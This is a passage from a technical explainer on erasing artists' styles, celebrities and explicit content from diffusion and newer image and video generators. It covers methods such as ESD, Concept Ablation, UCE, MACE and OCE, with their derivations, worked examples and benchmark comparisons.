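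SLD can also delay the correction for a few steps so that the overall composition forms first. The medium setting delays it for ten of the roughly 50 steps that most models use, and the strongest setting applies it from the start. A momentum term strengthens corrections that keep pointing in the same direction.

Schramowski and colleagues tested Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) on 4,703 prompts likely to produce violence, nudity and other offensive content, generating ten images per prompt. Two automatic detectors flagged 39% of the images from ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4, 18% with a negative prompt, 19% with medium SLD and 9% with SLD's strongest setting. False alarms alone would lead the detectors to flag roughly 9% of images. SLD did better than the negative prompt only at its two stronger settings, though the paper concludes that negative prompts work less well than SLD.

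SLD works only if the model has already learned the concept to be avoided, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against excluding all offensive material from the training data. They also warn that reversing the sign of the correction would make the model generate mainly offensive pictures.

Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that SLD distorts harmless parts of the picture because it uses a single negative description for a broad category. Their method divides the category into narrower ones, finds the areas of the picture that match each, and steers those areas towards a safe alternative, such as a clothed person instead of a naked one. They tested it on nudity, violence and similar content. It might work for a celebrity's face, which occupies one area, but there is less to localise in an artist's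 style, which covers the whole picture.

A hosted service can add a name to the steering text or remove one in seconds, but anyone running an open-weight model can delete the steering.

### Deriving the ESD target

ESD starts from a description of the model the developer would like to have. Let $\theta^{*}$ be the original weights and $\theta$ the new ones. The new model should produce an image $x$ less often the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

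$$P_\theta(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

$P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows the concept, such as a certain artist's style, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two images, one with a 0.9 probability of being in the style and the other with 0.01. With $\eta=1$, the new model produces the second image 90 times as often as the first.

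A diffusion model doesn't calculate $P(c\mid x)$ directly, but Bayes' rule expresses it in terms the model can supply:

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid c)\,P(c)}{P(x)}$$

Substituting this and taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. The next step is to take the gradient with respect to the image, which is the direction of change that raises the probability fastest. $P(c)$ doesn't depend on the image, so it drops out:

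$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\,\bigl[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\bigr]$$

A diffusion network's noise prediction is an estimate of such a gradient for the noisy picture, multiplied by a negative factor that depends only on the step. The factor is the same in every term, so it cancels, and predictions can replace the gradients:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\bigr]$$

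The right-hand side is the training target. It is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a negative guidance scale, $\alpha=-\eta$. Given the artist's name, the new model is trained to predict what the old model would predict when guided away from that artist.

Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the original network predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the artist's name. The name adds 0.3, so with $\eta=1$ the target is $0.2-0.3=-0.1$.

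Guidance then magnifies the change. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction was $0.2+7.5\times(0.5-0.2)=2.45$. If the prediction without a prompt is still 0.2 after training, the guided prediction becomes $0.2+7.5\times(-0.1-0.2)=-2.05$. The name now steers the picture away from the style as strongly as it used to steer it towards the style. With $\eta=0$, the target would be 0.2 and the name would have no effect.

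ESD's derivation begins with everything the model might produce, whatever the prompt, but the training target applies only when the network receives the name as input. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) argue in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* that ESD therefore suppresses a style mainly in response to the name and similar inputs.

### The training loop

ESD needs two copies of the network, one frozen and one trainable. Each training step works as follows:

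1. The trainable copy starts from noise and partly denoises it, with the artist's name as the prompt. This gives a half-finished latent, $z_t$.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in $z_t$ twice, once with the name and once without.
3. The program combines the two predictions into the target.
4. The trainable copy makes its own prediction with the name, and the program adjusts its weights to bring this closer to the target.

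Gandikota and colleagues repeat this for 1,000 steps, with one latent per step and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which keeps each change to the weights small. The developer supplies only the name and doesn't have to collect the artist's works, because the model trains on its own half-finished pictures.

The bracket in the formula is the difference between the two predictions. When Gandikota and colleagues amplified it tenfold and ran it through the decoder, they could see the style's patterns in the result. ESD trains the model to subtract those patterns.

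A developer can use the same procedure to erase a single painting, but adds noise to a picture of the painting instead of having the model generate the latent. Erasing Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* this way had little effect on the model's ability to imitate his general style.

### Which layers to train

ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network, and ESD-u changes only the other layers.

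Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for erasing an artist's name. After they used it on Van Gogh, the model no longer produced his style when a prompt named him, and its images in other artists' styles changed little. ESD-u also removed features of Van Gogh's style from the model's images in many other artists' styles. The layers that ESD-u trains help to draw brushwork whatever the prompt says, so it can't easily remove short, swirling strokes from Van Gogh's style alone.

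The wider effect helps with nudity, because a prompt can produce a nude picture without mentioning nudity. On the 4,703 test prompts, ESD-u cut the number of images flagged by a nudity detector from 796 to 134, about a third as many as Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced. In a related test on sexual content, with $\eta=3$ for both versions, detectors flagged 35% of images before the edit, 23% with ESD-x and 12% with ESD-u.

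Erasing a celebrity's face falls between these cases. The name is specific, like an artist's, but a model can also produce the face from a description, which is a reason to change more than the cross-attention layers.

ESD-x responds partly to meaning, not only to the exact words used in training. In one experiment, Gandikota and colleagues erased descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in an average of 38 across five such descriptions.

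Raising $\eta$ erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to unrelated images. With ESD-u, $\eta=1$ removed 83% of the flagged nudity and reduced a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%, while $\eta=10$ removed 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%. Most of the benefit therefore comes at the lowest setting, which Gandikota and colleagues also used for artists.

### The user study on artists

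Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-x on four contemporary artists (Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng) and the Japanese series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. They compared it with negative prompts and medium SLD, using the artist's name as the unwanted concept in both.

Thirteen participants gave about 170 ratings each. For each rating, they looked at five real works by an artist and a sixth image, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth. That image could be another real work by the artist, a work by a similar human artist, or an image generated from a prompt such as "Art by [artist]".

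| Further image | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| Stable Diffusion, unedited | 3.21 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Stable Diffusion with a negative prompt | 2.22 |
| Stable Diffusion with medium SLD | 2.00 |
| Stable Diffusion after ESD-x | 1.12 |

Participants found the original model's imitations about as convincing as real works by a similar artist. After the model was edited with ESD-x, they were nearly certain that the artist hadn't made the images.

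The three methods' formulas may explain their order. Suppose the prompt says little more than the artist's name, so that the network predicts nearly 0.5 both for the prompt and for the name alone, and 0.2 without either. With a negative prompt, the two predictions in the bracket almost cancel, which leaves about 0.5, the ordinary prediction for the artist without the amplification. SLD at full strength cancels the name's contribution and leaves about 0.2. ESD goes well past that, to –2.05.

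A rating of 1.12 may therefore partly measure how far ESD pushes images away from the artist, as well as the absence of the style. The prompts contained little besides the name, so a model with the name erased had almost nothing else to draw, and participants could have given a low rating because the subject was wrong. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SLD because the study didn't include its stronger settings.

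When the prompt named an artist other than the erased one, ESD-x's images scored 2.92 on average, compared with 2.50 for SLD and 2.44 for negative prompts. ESD-x therefore interfered least of the three with other styles, though the unedited model scored higher, at 3.21.

### Replacing the name with something generic

Kim and Qi say that fine-tuning methods generally train the new model so that its prediction for the erased name matches the old model's prediction for some target. ESD's target is a direction away from the artist. The target can also be something specific for the model to draw instead.

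Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call this substitute the anchor. For Van Gogh's paintings the anchor is paintings in general, and for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, it is any cat. Their method, Concept Ablation, reduces the difference between two predictions:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{anchor}},t)\bigr)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{name}},t)\rVert\,\right]$$

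The weight $w_t$ varies with the step. The "sg" ("stop gradient") means that training treats the anchor's prediction as fixed. Without it, training could reduce the difference by making ordinary paintings look more like Van Gogh's. In the numerical example, if the network predicts 0.3 for "painting", then 0.3 becomes the target for the artist's name. The guided prediction is then $0.2+7.5\times 0.1=0.95$, the same as for a generic painting prompt.

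To remove a style, Kumari and colleagues collected 200 captions similar to the word "painting" and had the model generate 1,000 images from them. They then added phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh" to the captions and trained the cross-attention layers for 100 steps. They report that the whole process takes about five minutes per concept, which presumably doesn't include generating the images.

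The method erased the styles of Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and Greg Rutkowski. The edited models produced pictures with similar content but without the artist's style. A variant closer to ordinary training paired the artist's name with generic paintings and trained the network to predict the noise added to them. This variant took twice as many steps, and its results were at best equally good and worse on some characters.

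Changing only the name's representation in the text encoder erased the name at least as well as training the cross-attention layers did, but a small spelling mistake was enough to bring the concept back. Training the cross-attention layers made the edit more robust to misspellings.

Concept Ablation can also stop a model from copying particular training pictures. To do this, it trains the whole denoising network on varied images generated from similar prompts. For eight prompts known to produce near-copies, this reduced the average share of outputs that were copies from 60.1% to 0.3%.

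This method requires someone to choose an anchor, the concept that replaces the erased one. Kumari and colleagues found that erasing Grumpy Cat worked with either "British Shorthair Cat" or "Felidae", the cat family, as the anchor. But Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that using the same generic anchor for every erased concept does unnecessary damage to other concepts. They measured how erasing one concept affected the rest and developed a method that picks a separate anchor for each erased concept.

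*SuMa* (2025) takes this further by representing the unwanted concept and a similar one as two subspaces, or sets of directions in the model's internal representation, and mapping the first onto the second. In one example, a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck. A close substitute preserves more of what the user wanted, but the closest match to an actor's face may be another real person, who could also object.

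Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse anchors by quietly replacing one concept with another, so that a request for Grumpy Cat, for example, produces the cartoon cat Garfield. A developer could also make an illustrator's name produce a competitor's style.

### Training on what the model should forget

Gradient ascent is the most direct way to make a model worse at something. It reverses normal training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error when it predicts the noise in pictures of the unwanted concept.

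Kumari and colleagues used a version of this as a baseline. It minimises

$$\max(1-L,\,0)+k\,\lVert\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert_2$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training error on images of the concept. The left-hand term falls as the error rises and reaches zero when the error is 1. The right-hand term penalises moving far from the original weights, and $k$, set to 10, balances the two.

This objective rewards any wrong prediction and gives the model no replacement to learn. With longer training, the images gradually turned into noise. The training also damaged similar concepts. When Kumari and colleagues erased the *Star Wars* robot R2-D2, the baseline changed pictures of BB-8, another robot from the films, more than Concept Ablation did.

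Task vectors approach the same goal from the other side. Pham and colleagues first train a copy of the model to be better at producing the concept, then subtract what it learned. If $\theta^{*}$ is the original weights and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ the weights after this fine-tuning, the edited model is

$$\theta=\theta^{*}-\beta\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta^{*})$$

The difference in brackets is the task vector, and $\beta$ is the strength of the edit. If fine-tuning raises one weight from 0.40 to 0.43, subtracting the vector with $\beta=2$ sets that weight to 0.34.

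The fine-tuning step uses real and generated images of the concept with empty captions, so the task vector isn't tied to particular words. This is the main difference from ESD and Concept Ablation, which both train the model's output for prompts that contain the concept's name.

Pham and colleagues first tested the idea on a small model that draws handwritten digits from a prompt of eight numbers. They erased the digit 0 in two ways, by subtracting a task vector and by training the model to draw other digits when asked for a 0. Then they searched a grid of 390,625 prompts, using five values for each number. After the model was trained to draw other digits, some prompts still produced a 0 with very high probability. After the task-vector edit, even the most successful prompt was much less likely to produce one. The full-size model has far too many possible prompts for such a search.

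Choosing $\beta$ for the full-size model is harder. If it is too low, the model still produces the style for some inputs, and if it is too high, everything else gets worse. To look for a compromise, Pham and colleagues find 100 artificial words that make the original model produce the concept. Each artificial word is a list of numbers given to the text encoder in place of the list for a real word. They select words at varying distances from the concept's name so that the set covers more than near-synonyms.

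They then try several values of $\beta$ and record, for each, the worst result among the 100 words and the model's performance on six unrelated prompts, including "art by Picasso" and "Brad Pitt". Leaving some layers out of the subtraction reduced the damage, but the best layers to leave out differed between concepts. A developer may therefore have to repeat the tuning for every name, whereas ESD used the same settings for all its artists.

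### Training against attempts to bring the name back

Adversarial training looks for inputs that defeat an erasure and trains the model to resist them too. *R.A.C.E* (2024) adds this to ESD. Existing ways of finding such inputs took too much computation to run repeatedly during training, so the paper introduces one that takes less.

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) works in two stages, named "search thoroughly enough" and "robustly erase once". The first uses adversarial training to find inputs that still produce the concept. The second erases the concept in a single round of fine-tuning, with an anchor to limit the damage to everything else. This combines steering away from the unwanted concept, as ESD does, with a substitute of the kind used in Concept Ablation.

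Researchers disagree about how well the anchor limits that damage. Srivatsan and colleagues report that STEREO largely preserves the model's usefulness. *SuMa* finds that STEREO reduces image quality in exchange for resistance to attack, and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) finds that it significantly harms concepts the model should keep. Both papers come from researchers promoting competing methods, who have a reason to emphasise STEREO's weaknesses.

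*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) makes a broader comparison. The researchers used each method to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles, then used classifiers to measure how often the edited models still produced recognisable images of them. The team includes some of the researchers who invented ESD and some who adapted task vectors to concept erasure.

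| Method | What the training does | Erased concept recognised | Unrelated concepts recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD-x | Matches a prediction steered away from the name, in cross-attention only | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | Does the same in other layers | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | Learns the concept better, then subtracts the change | 2.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | Finds inputs that restore the concept, then erases once with an anchor | 0.0% | 52.8% |
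| Gradient ascent | Increases the prediction error on the concept | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All five methods nearly always blocked an ordinary request for the erased concept. STEREO did almost as badly as gradient ascent on unrelated concepts, which supports its critics. The averages come mostly from objects, so the damage from erasing an artist's name could be different. For a developer worried only about people typing the name, ESD-x gives nearly the same protection with much less damage to unrelated concepts. The more damaging methods make sense only if they also stop people who search for another way to get the picture.

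Newer methods try to reduce the damage to other concepts. AdvUnlearn, which Xie and colleagues describe in their survey, trains the text encoder against attacks and adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on a list of concepts to keep. The developer has to choose these concepts, and the penalty doesn't directly protect any others.

*AEGIS* (Li et al.) uses no extra data for the concepts to keep. Each training step produces one adjustment that erases the target concept and another that preserves the others. When the two conflict, the method removes only the part of the preserving adjustment that works against the erasure. Li et al. report that fewer attacks succeed than with earlier methods and that image quality is as good or better.

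## Editing many names at once, and in newer models

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, cite a catalogue of more than 1,800 artists whose styles diffusion models can mimic. Fine-tuning a model to remove these artists one at a time is slow, and each round can undo earlier ones or do more damage to the rest of the model. The paper's method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), calculates new weights for all the names together in less than a minute, without training.

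### Solving for the new weights

UCE changes only $W_K$ and $W_V$, the matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn the encoded prompt into keys and values. The developer decides what each matrix should produce for each listed name, then solves for the matrix that comes closest overall:

$$\min_{W}\;\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^{*}\rVert_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2$$

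$E$ is the set of names to erase and $P$ the set to keep, with each name represented by its encoding, $c$. For an erased artist, the new output $v_i^{*}$ is whatever the old matrix produced for a generic word such as "art". For a kept name, the output should stay the same. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives the answer directly. Let the columns of $C_E$ be the encodings of the erased names, those of $V^{*}$ their new outputs, and those of $C_P$ the encodings of the kept names. Then

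$$W=\bigl(V^{*}C_E^{T}+W^{\text{old}}C_PC_P^{T}\bigr)\bigl(C_EC_E^{T}+C_PC_P^{T}\bigr)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed encodings together span the embedding space. TIME, an earlier method that UCE extends, guarantees an inverse by adding a multiple of the identity matrix.

Suppose that encodings have only two numbers and that the old matrix is the identity, so every name comes out as it went in. We want to send the erased name $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and keep the name $(0,1)$ where it is. The right-hand bracket is then the identity, and the formula gives

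$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix meets both requirements exactly. But it also moves a third name, which is on neither list, from $(0.8,0.6)$ to $(0,1.4)$, reducing its first number to zero and more than doubling its second.

Adding the third name to the keep list helps only partly. A two-by-two matrix can't satisfy all three requirements, so the formula would produce a matrix that meets none of them exactly. Encodings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, so a matrix there can meet many more requirements at once, but a long enough list of erased names will exceed its limit too.

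Gandikota and colleagues tested this with a list of 1,000 artists. When they erased 100 and kept the other 900, the model still drew everyday scenes about as well as before, with a CLIP score of 30.08 (31.32 for the original model) and an FID of 15.09 (14.49 for the original). When they erased 500 and kept the other 500, the CLIP score fell to 21.06 and the FID rose to 72.40. They suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. Another possible explanation is that a matrix that has to send hundreds of names pointing in different directions to the same output for "art" will also send much of the remaining vocabulary there.

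The keep list may matter as much as the number of erased names. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, also used UCE to erase 100 artists but kept only 100 others, and FID rose to 77.72, about as bad as the result for 500 erased and 500 kept.

### One adapter per name

MACE (mass concept erasure) combines this kind of direct calculation with a small amount of training. It is based on the observation that changing a name's own encoding isn't enough, because the name also affects the encodings of the words around it. When Lu and colleagues replaced the encoding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy.

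MACE first recalculates the key and value matrices for the words surrounding a name. In "a photo of Bill Clinton", for example, "a photo of" should produce the same keys and values as it would if a generic term replaced the name. This step does not change the name's own keys and values.

An adapter then deals with the name itself. The model generates eight pictures of the person, and a segmentation program marks where the person appears in each. Training reduces the attention that those positions pay to the name:

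$$\min\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{l}\lVert A^{i}_{t,l}\odot M\rVert_F^2$$

$S$ is the set of tokens in the name, $A^{i}_{t,l}$ is the attention paid to token $i$ in layer $l$ at step $t$, and $M$ is the mask that marks the person. The $\odot$ multiplies the attention map and the mask position by position, so attention outside the mask incurs no penalty.

The adapter is trained mostly on the later denoising steps, when a person's identity appears. Early in denoising, portraits of Bill Clinton and Bill Murray are both just a vague head, so a change at that point affects everyone called Bill.

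Finally, MACE merges the adapters into one set of weights by solving another least-squares problem. The merged matrix should process each erased name as that name's own adapter would, and ordinary text as before. Averaging the adapters would make them interfere with each other. Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities with different versions of the method and used a face recogniser to count how often the model still produced the erased people and 100 others.

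| Version | Erased celebrities recognised | Kept celebrities recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Surrounding words only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| With adapters, averaged | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| With adapters, merged by least squares | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| The same, trained mainly on later steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

The merging and the timing both matter, but Lu and colleagues say that focusing on later steps helps mostly when the erased names share words with names that should stay, and adds little for short lists without such overlaps.

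MACE also did well on artists. After it erased 100 styles, the CLIP score for prompts naming the erased artists fell from 29.63 to 22.59, while the score for 100 other artists fell only from 28.90 to 28.58. ESD-x lowered both scores to about 21, so it also removed artists it should have kept.

### Keeping the general idea of a person

Erasing many celebrities from a model may also make it worse at drawing people in general. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) shows that pictures of "person" deteriorate as the number of erased celebrities rises from 10 to 50. The paper's method, SuPLoRA, groups similar names under a broader term such as "person" and trains one adapter per group instead of one per name.

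An adapter made of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, changes the output for an encoding $h$ from $Wh$ to $Wh+ABh$. SuPLoRA chooses $B$ so that $Bh$ is zero for the encodings of "person", then freezes $B$ and trains only $A$. The adapter therefore can't change the result for that word, whatever $A$ learns. SuPLoRA then merges the group adapters in much the same way as MACE.

Tu and colleagues erased 30 celebrities, 30 kinds of object and four terms for explicit content from a single model. A recogniser still identified the erased celebrities in 7.5% of images meant to show them, compared with 6.3% for MACE, but it identified the kept celebrities in 83.4% of images, compared with 78.5% for MACE. The adapters took up 154 MB of storage, compared with 198 MB for MACE.

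Another comparison raises doubts about how much the careful choice of $B$ helps. For broad terms such as "person", an ordinary adapter had a CLIP score of 25.19, compared with 26.08 when a random $B$ was frozen and 26.21 with SuPLoRA's $B$. Most of the improvement therefore came from training fewer numbers. The choice mattered more for the kept celebrities, where recognition rose from 79.1% with the ordinary adapter to 81.1% with the random $B$ and 83.4% with SuPLoRA's.

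*GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) limits interference while the model is running. It estimates which internal directions respond to a concept and switches on that concept's adapter only when the current picture activates those directions strongly. When several erased concepts share directions, it adjusts the adapters' weights so that they don't make the same correction twice. The adapters and their switches stay separate from the original weights, so anyone running an open-weight model could leave them out.

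### Rotating the weights

UCE adds a correction to each matrix, which can change both the lengths of the matrix's columns and the angles between them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, argue that this causes much of the damage. They altered the key and value matrices in three ways and prompted the model for a cat after each change. Halving every weight made almost no difference. Rotating all the columns together changed the cat into something else, and rotating each column separately ruined the picture. They conclude that a concept's meaning depends mainly on direction and that image quality depends on the angles between columns. The evidence is thin because it comes from pictures of a single concept, but it motivates a simple method.

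Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE) replaces $W$ with $PW$, where $P$ can rotate or reflect but can't stretch. For a single concept, the objective is much the same as UCE's:

$$\min_{P^{T}P=I}\;\lVert PWC_1-WC_{*}\rVert_F^2+\lVert PWC_0-WC_0\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $C_1$, $C_{*}$ and $C_0$ are the encodings of the erased concepts, their substitutes and the concepts to keep, respectively. Finding $P$ is a standard problem with a direct solution. The program computes $M=WC_{*}(WC_1)^{T}+WC_0(WC_0)^{T}$, factors it as $U\Sigma V^{T}$ by singular value decomposition, and sets $P=UV^{T}$.

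In the two-dimensional example, this restriction prevents the edit from bringing the erased and kept names together at $(0,1)$, because they start at right angles and a rotation preserves that angle. The best rotation turns everything by 45 degrees. It moves the erased name only halfway, to about $(0.71,0.71)$, and moves the kept name to about $(-0.71,0.71)$. The unlisted name lands at about $(0.14,0.99)$, so its length is still 1, unlike under UCE.

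Real encodings leave more room, but exact targets for many names still conflict. For long lists, Sun and colleagues therefore treat the erased names as one subspace and push it away from directions unrelated to the substitutes, instead of giving each name an exact target. When they erased 100 celebrities, the recognition rate for those celebrities was 3.4% with this method and 7.6% with exact targets. They acknowledge that the resulting pictures may fall between the old meaning and the substitute.

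Erasing the 100 celebrities took 4.3 seconds on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The method also needs a summary of ordinary captions, which takes another three seconds to compute but can be reused for every later edit.

### From 10 names to 100

Sun and colleagues compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing 10, 50 and then 100 celebrities. For each test, they generated 500 images of the erased celebrities and 500 images of 100 other people. *SPEED* (2025) is another method that calculates its edits directly.

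| Method | Erased celebrities recognised (10 / 50 / 100) | Kept celebrities recognised (10 / 50 / 100) | Time for 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 94.4% / 97.1% / 99.2% | 97.5% | – |
| ESD | 9.8% / 26.2% / 18.8% | 34.9% / 34.5% / 24.2% | 30 minutes |
| UCE | 2.5% / 38.9% / 58.7% | 90.9% / 88.3% / 76.8% | 2.1 seconds |
| MACE | 1.9% / 3.8% / 8.0% | 96.7% / 93.2% / 91.6% | 30 minutes |
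| SPEED | 3.2% / 4.0% / 5.2% | 96.5% / 95.1% / 92.7% | 5.0 seconds |
| OCE | 0.6% / 2.7% / 3.4% | 96.9% / 95.9% / 94.4% | 4.3 seconds |

UCE works well for 10 names but fails at 100, where the model still produces most of the people UCE was meant to erase. MACE, SPEED and OCE decline much more gradually as names are added. OCE has the best results of the three, but each result is based on 500 images, so its lead over SPEED at 100 names could be due to chance.

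OCE's accuracy matters more than its speed, because a developer who edits a model once before release can wait half an hour for MACE. Reported times also vary a lot. Tu and colleagues list 218 minutes for UCE, but it took seconds in Sun and colleagues' test.

The retention figures may be optimistic, because the 100 kept celebrities appear to be the same people the edits were told to preserve. As the example with $(0.8,0.6)$ shows, the risk is to names on neither list, and a developer can't list everyone. However, Gandikota and colleagues checked artists on neither list and found that UCE changed their styles less than ESD-x and two other fine-tuning methods did.

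Low recognition of the erased celebrities can also be misleading because, as *TEA* (2026) points out, a picture with no face counts as a successful erasure. Lu and colleagues found that ESD often produced such pictures when a prompt named an erased celebrity. A user who asks for a banned actor can still use a picture of a stranger, but not one with no person in it.

None of these celebrity tests goes beyond 100 names. Lu and colleagues warn that MACE's decline between 10 and 100 names could become a serious limitation when erasing thousands. Kim and Qi report that another method, EMCID, can make more than 1,000 edits at once. It first trains new representations for the concepts and then calculates the weight changes directly. But UCE can also make 1,000 edits at once, and the resulting model is close to useless, so the number of edits means little without a measure of what the model can still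 generate.

### Flow-matching models

Newer image models differ from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022, in ways that matter for erasure. Stable Diffusion 3 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction and speed at which to move a noisy picture towards a finished one) instead of noise. FLUX also replaces the older type of network with a transformer, adds a second text encoder and lacks the separate cross-attention layers that UCE, MACE and OCE were designed to edit.

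*FlowErase-RL* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by rewarding the finished picture, whatever the network's internal design. Given a prompt such as "a field in the style of Van Gogh", the model generates several pictures. CLIP scores each one against the same prompt without the artist's name, and the program compares the scores within the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is one picture's score, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes pictures with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. A second reward, on unrelated prompts, discourages the model from drifting from its original pictures. The program gives this second reward a larger share of the training when erasure is going well.

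The paper says that the architectural differences make older methods ineffective on FLUX, but its results are mixed. After FlowErase-RL, a classifier listed Van Gogh among its top three guesses for two of the 50 pictures prompted in his style (4%). ESD, adapted to FLUX, had the same score. ESD did fail on objects. The edited models still produced 55% of the objects they should have lost and only 55% of those they should have kept, compared with 0.8% and 98.1% for FlowErase-RL.

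FlowErase-RL does not scale nearly as well as the best methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model kept 97.5% of its ability to draw other objects when one was erased, 91.5% when three were erased, and only 71.3% when five were. FID rose from 38.85 for one object to 75.07 for ten. The tests included only one artist, Van Gogh, and no celebrities.

Other researchers have tried erasing celebrities from flow-matching models, but only a few at a time. Sun and colleagues moved OCE to FLUX by editing layers that process the text encoding, and show pictures in which Elon Musk no longer appears. *GEM* (2026) tested Albert Einstein and Angela Merkel on FLUX. In a small check on Stable Diffusion 3, GEM left the target recognisable in two images out of 100 and scored 90 out of 100 for the concepts it should keep, compared with about 83 for ESD. EraseFlow removed the target completely but scored only about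 31 for the concepts it should keep. So erasing a single name from a flow-matching model looks feasible, but it is still unknown whether this works for 100 names.

### Video models

Video generators can also produce celebrities and artists' styles. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) presents CLEAR, a method that acts on the text encoder. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal state as a long list of features, most of them zero. CLEAR finds the features specific to a concept by comparing prompts that contain the concept with similar prompts that don't. It also searches for the encoder layer where those features are easiest to separate from everything else, and subtracts them at that layer while the model generates a video.

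Xie and colleagues tested CLEAR on the video model Wan2.2 with five public figures, one at a time. They used a face-recognition network to score how closely the people in the videos resembled the real ones. CLEAR lowered the average similarity from 0.50 to 0.015, while T2VUnlearning, a fine-tuning method, lowered it to 0.022. The researchers write that CLEAR had the lowest score for every celebrity, but in their results T2VUnlearning scored lower for three of the five. On a smaller model, CogVideoX, CLEAR lowered the average only from 0.46 to 0.18.

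The results for artists were uneven too. On Wan2.2, a score for how well the video matched the prompt fell from 0.239 to 0.107 when the prompt named Van Gogh, but only from 0.180 to 0.140 when it named Picasso.

CLEAR leaves the video model's own weights unchanged, so, like a negative prompt, it suits a hosted service but not an open-weight model.

*EraseSAE* (2026) tested how erasing one celebrity affects recognition of others on a third video model, HunyuanVideo. A competing method, VideoEraser, cut recognition of Donald Trump to 3%, but recognition of four other celebrities was only 52% afterwards.

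### Autoregressive generators

Erasure is harder in visual autoregressive models, which first produce a coarse version of the whole picture and then add finer detail in stages, each depending on the ones before. *SACE* (2026) notes that mistakes at the coarse stages can build up as the model adds detail. So an edit that slightly disturbs the first stage can spoil all the later ones.

*Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) tried several diffusion methods on such a model. UCE "almost entirely fails" there, apparently because the model isn't very sensitive to changes in the word encodings. ESD's adding and subtracting of predictions often made generation collapse. The original Concept Ablation destroyed the model's ability to follow prompts, so the researchers had to change the method's training targets.

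Methods designed for these models do better. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) also found that simple fine-tuning made errors build up severely. Training the erased concept to match a substitute restored stable generation, but training the whole network this way changed the style of unrelated pictures. Its method therefore updates only selected parts of the network and adds a penalty for changing unrelated concepts. *EAR* (2025) fine-tunes Janus-Pro, in which a language model produces the codes for an image. That design is closer to OpenAI's description of GPT-4o's image generator, though nobody outside OpenAI can test an edit on that model.

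### Use in products

There appears to be no public report of a major developer using concept erasure in a product. Lu and colleagues recommend MACE to companies preparing to release new models, but this is only a proposal. One of the researchers behind OCE works at Ant Group, a large Chinese technology company, but the paper reports only laboratory tests. OpenAI credits refusals and filters in its safety documents, and Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.

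A company that runs its own service has little reason to choose erasure, because filters are easier to change. Erasure would be more useful to a company that publishes its model's weights, but most large-scale tests have used a model from 2022, and such a company would want to release a newer one.

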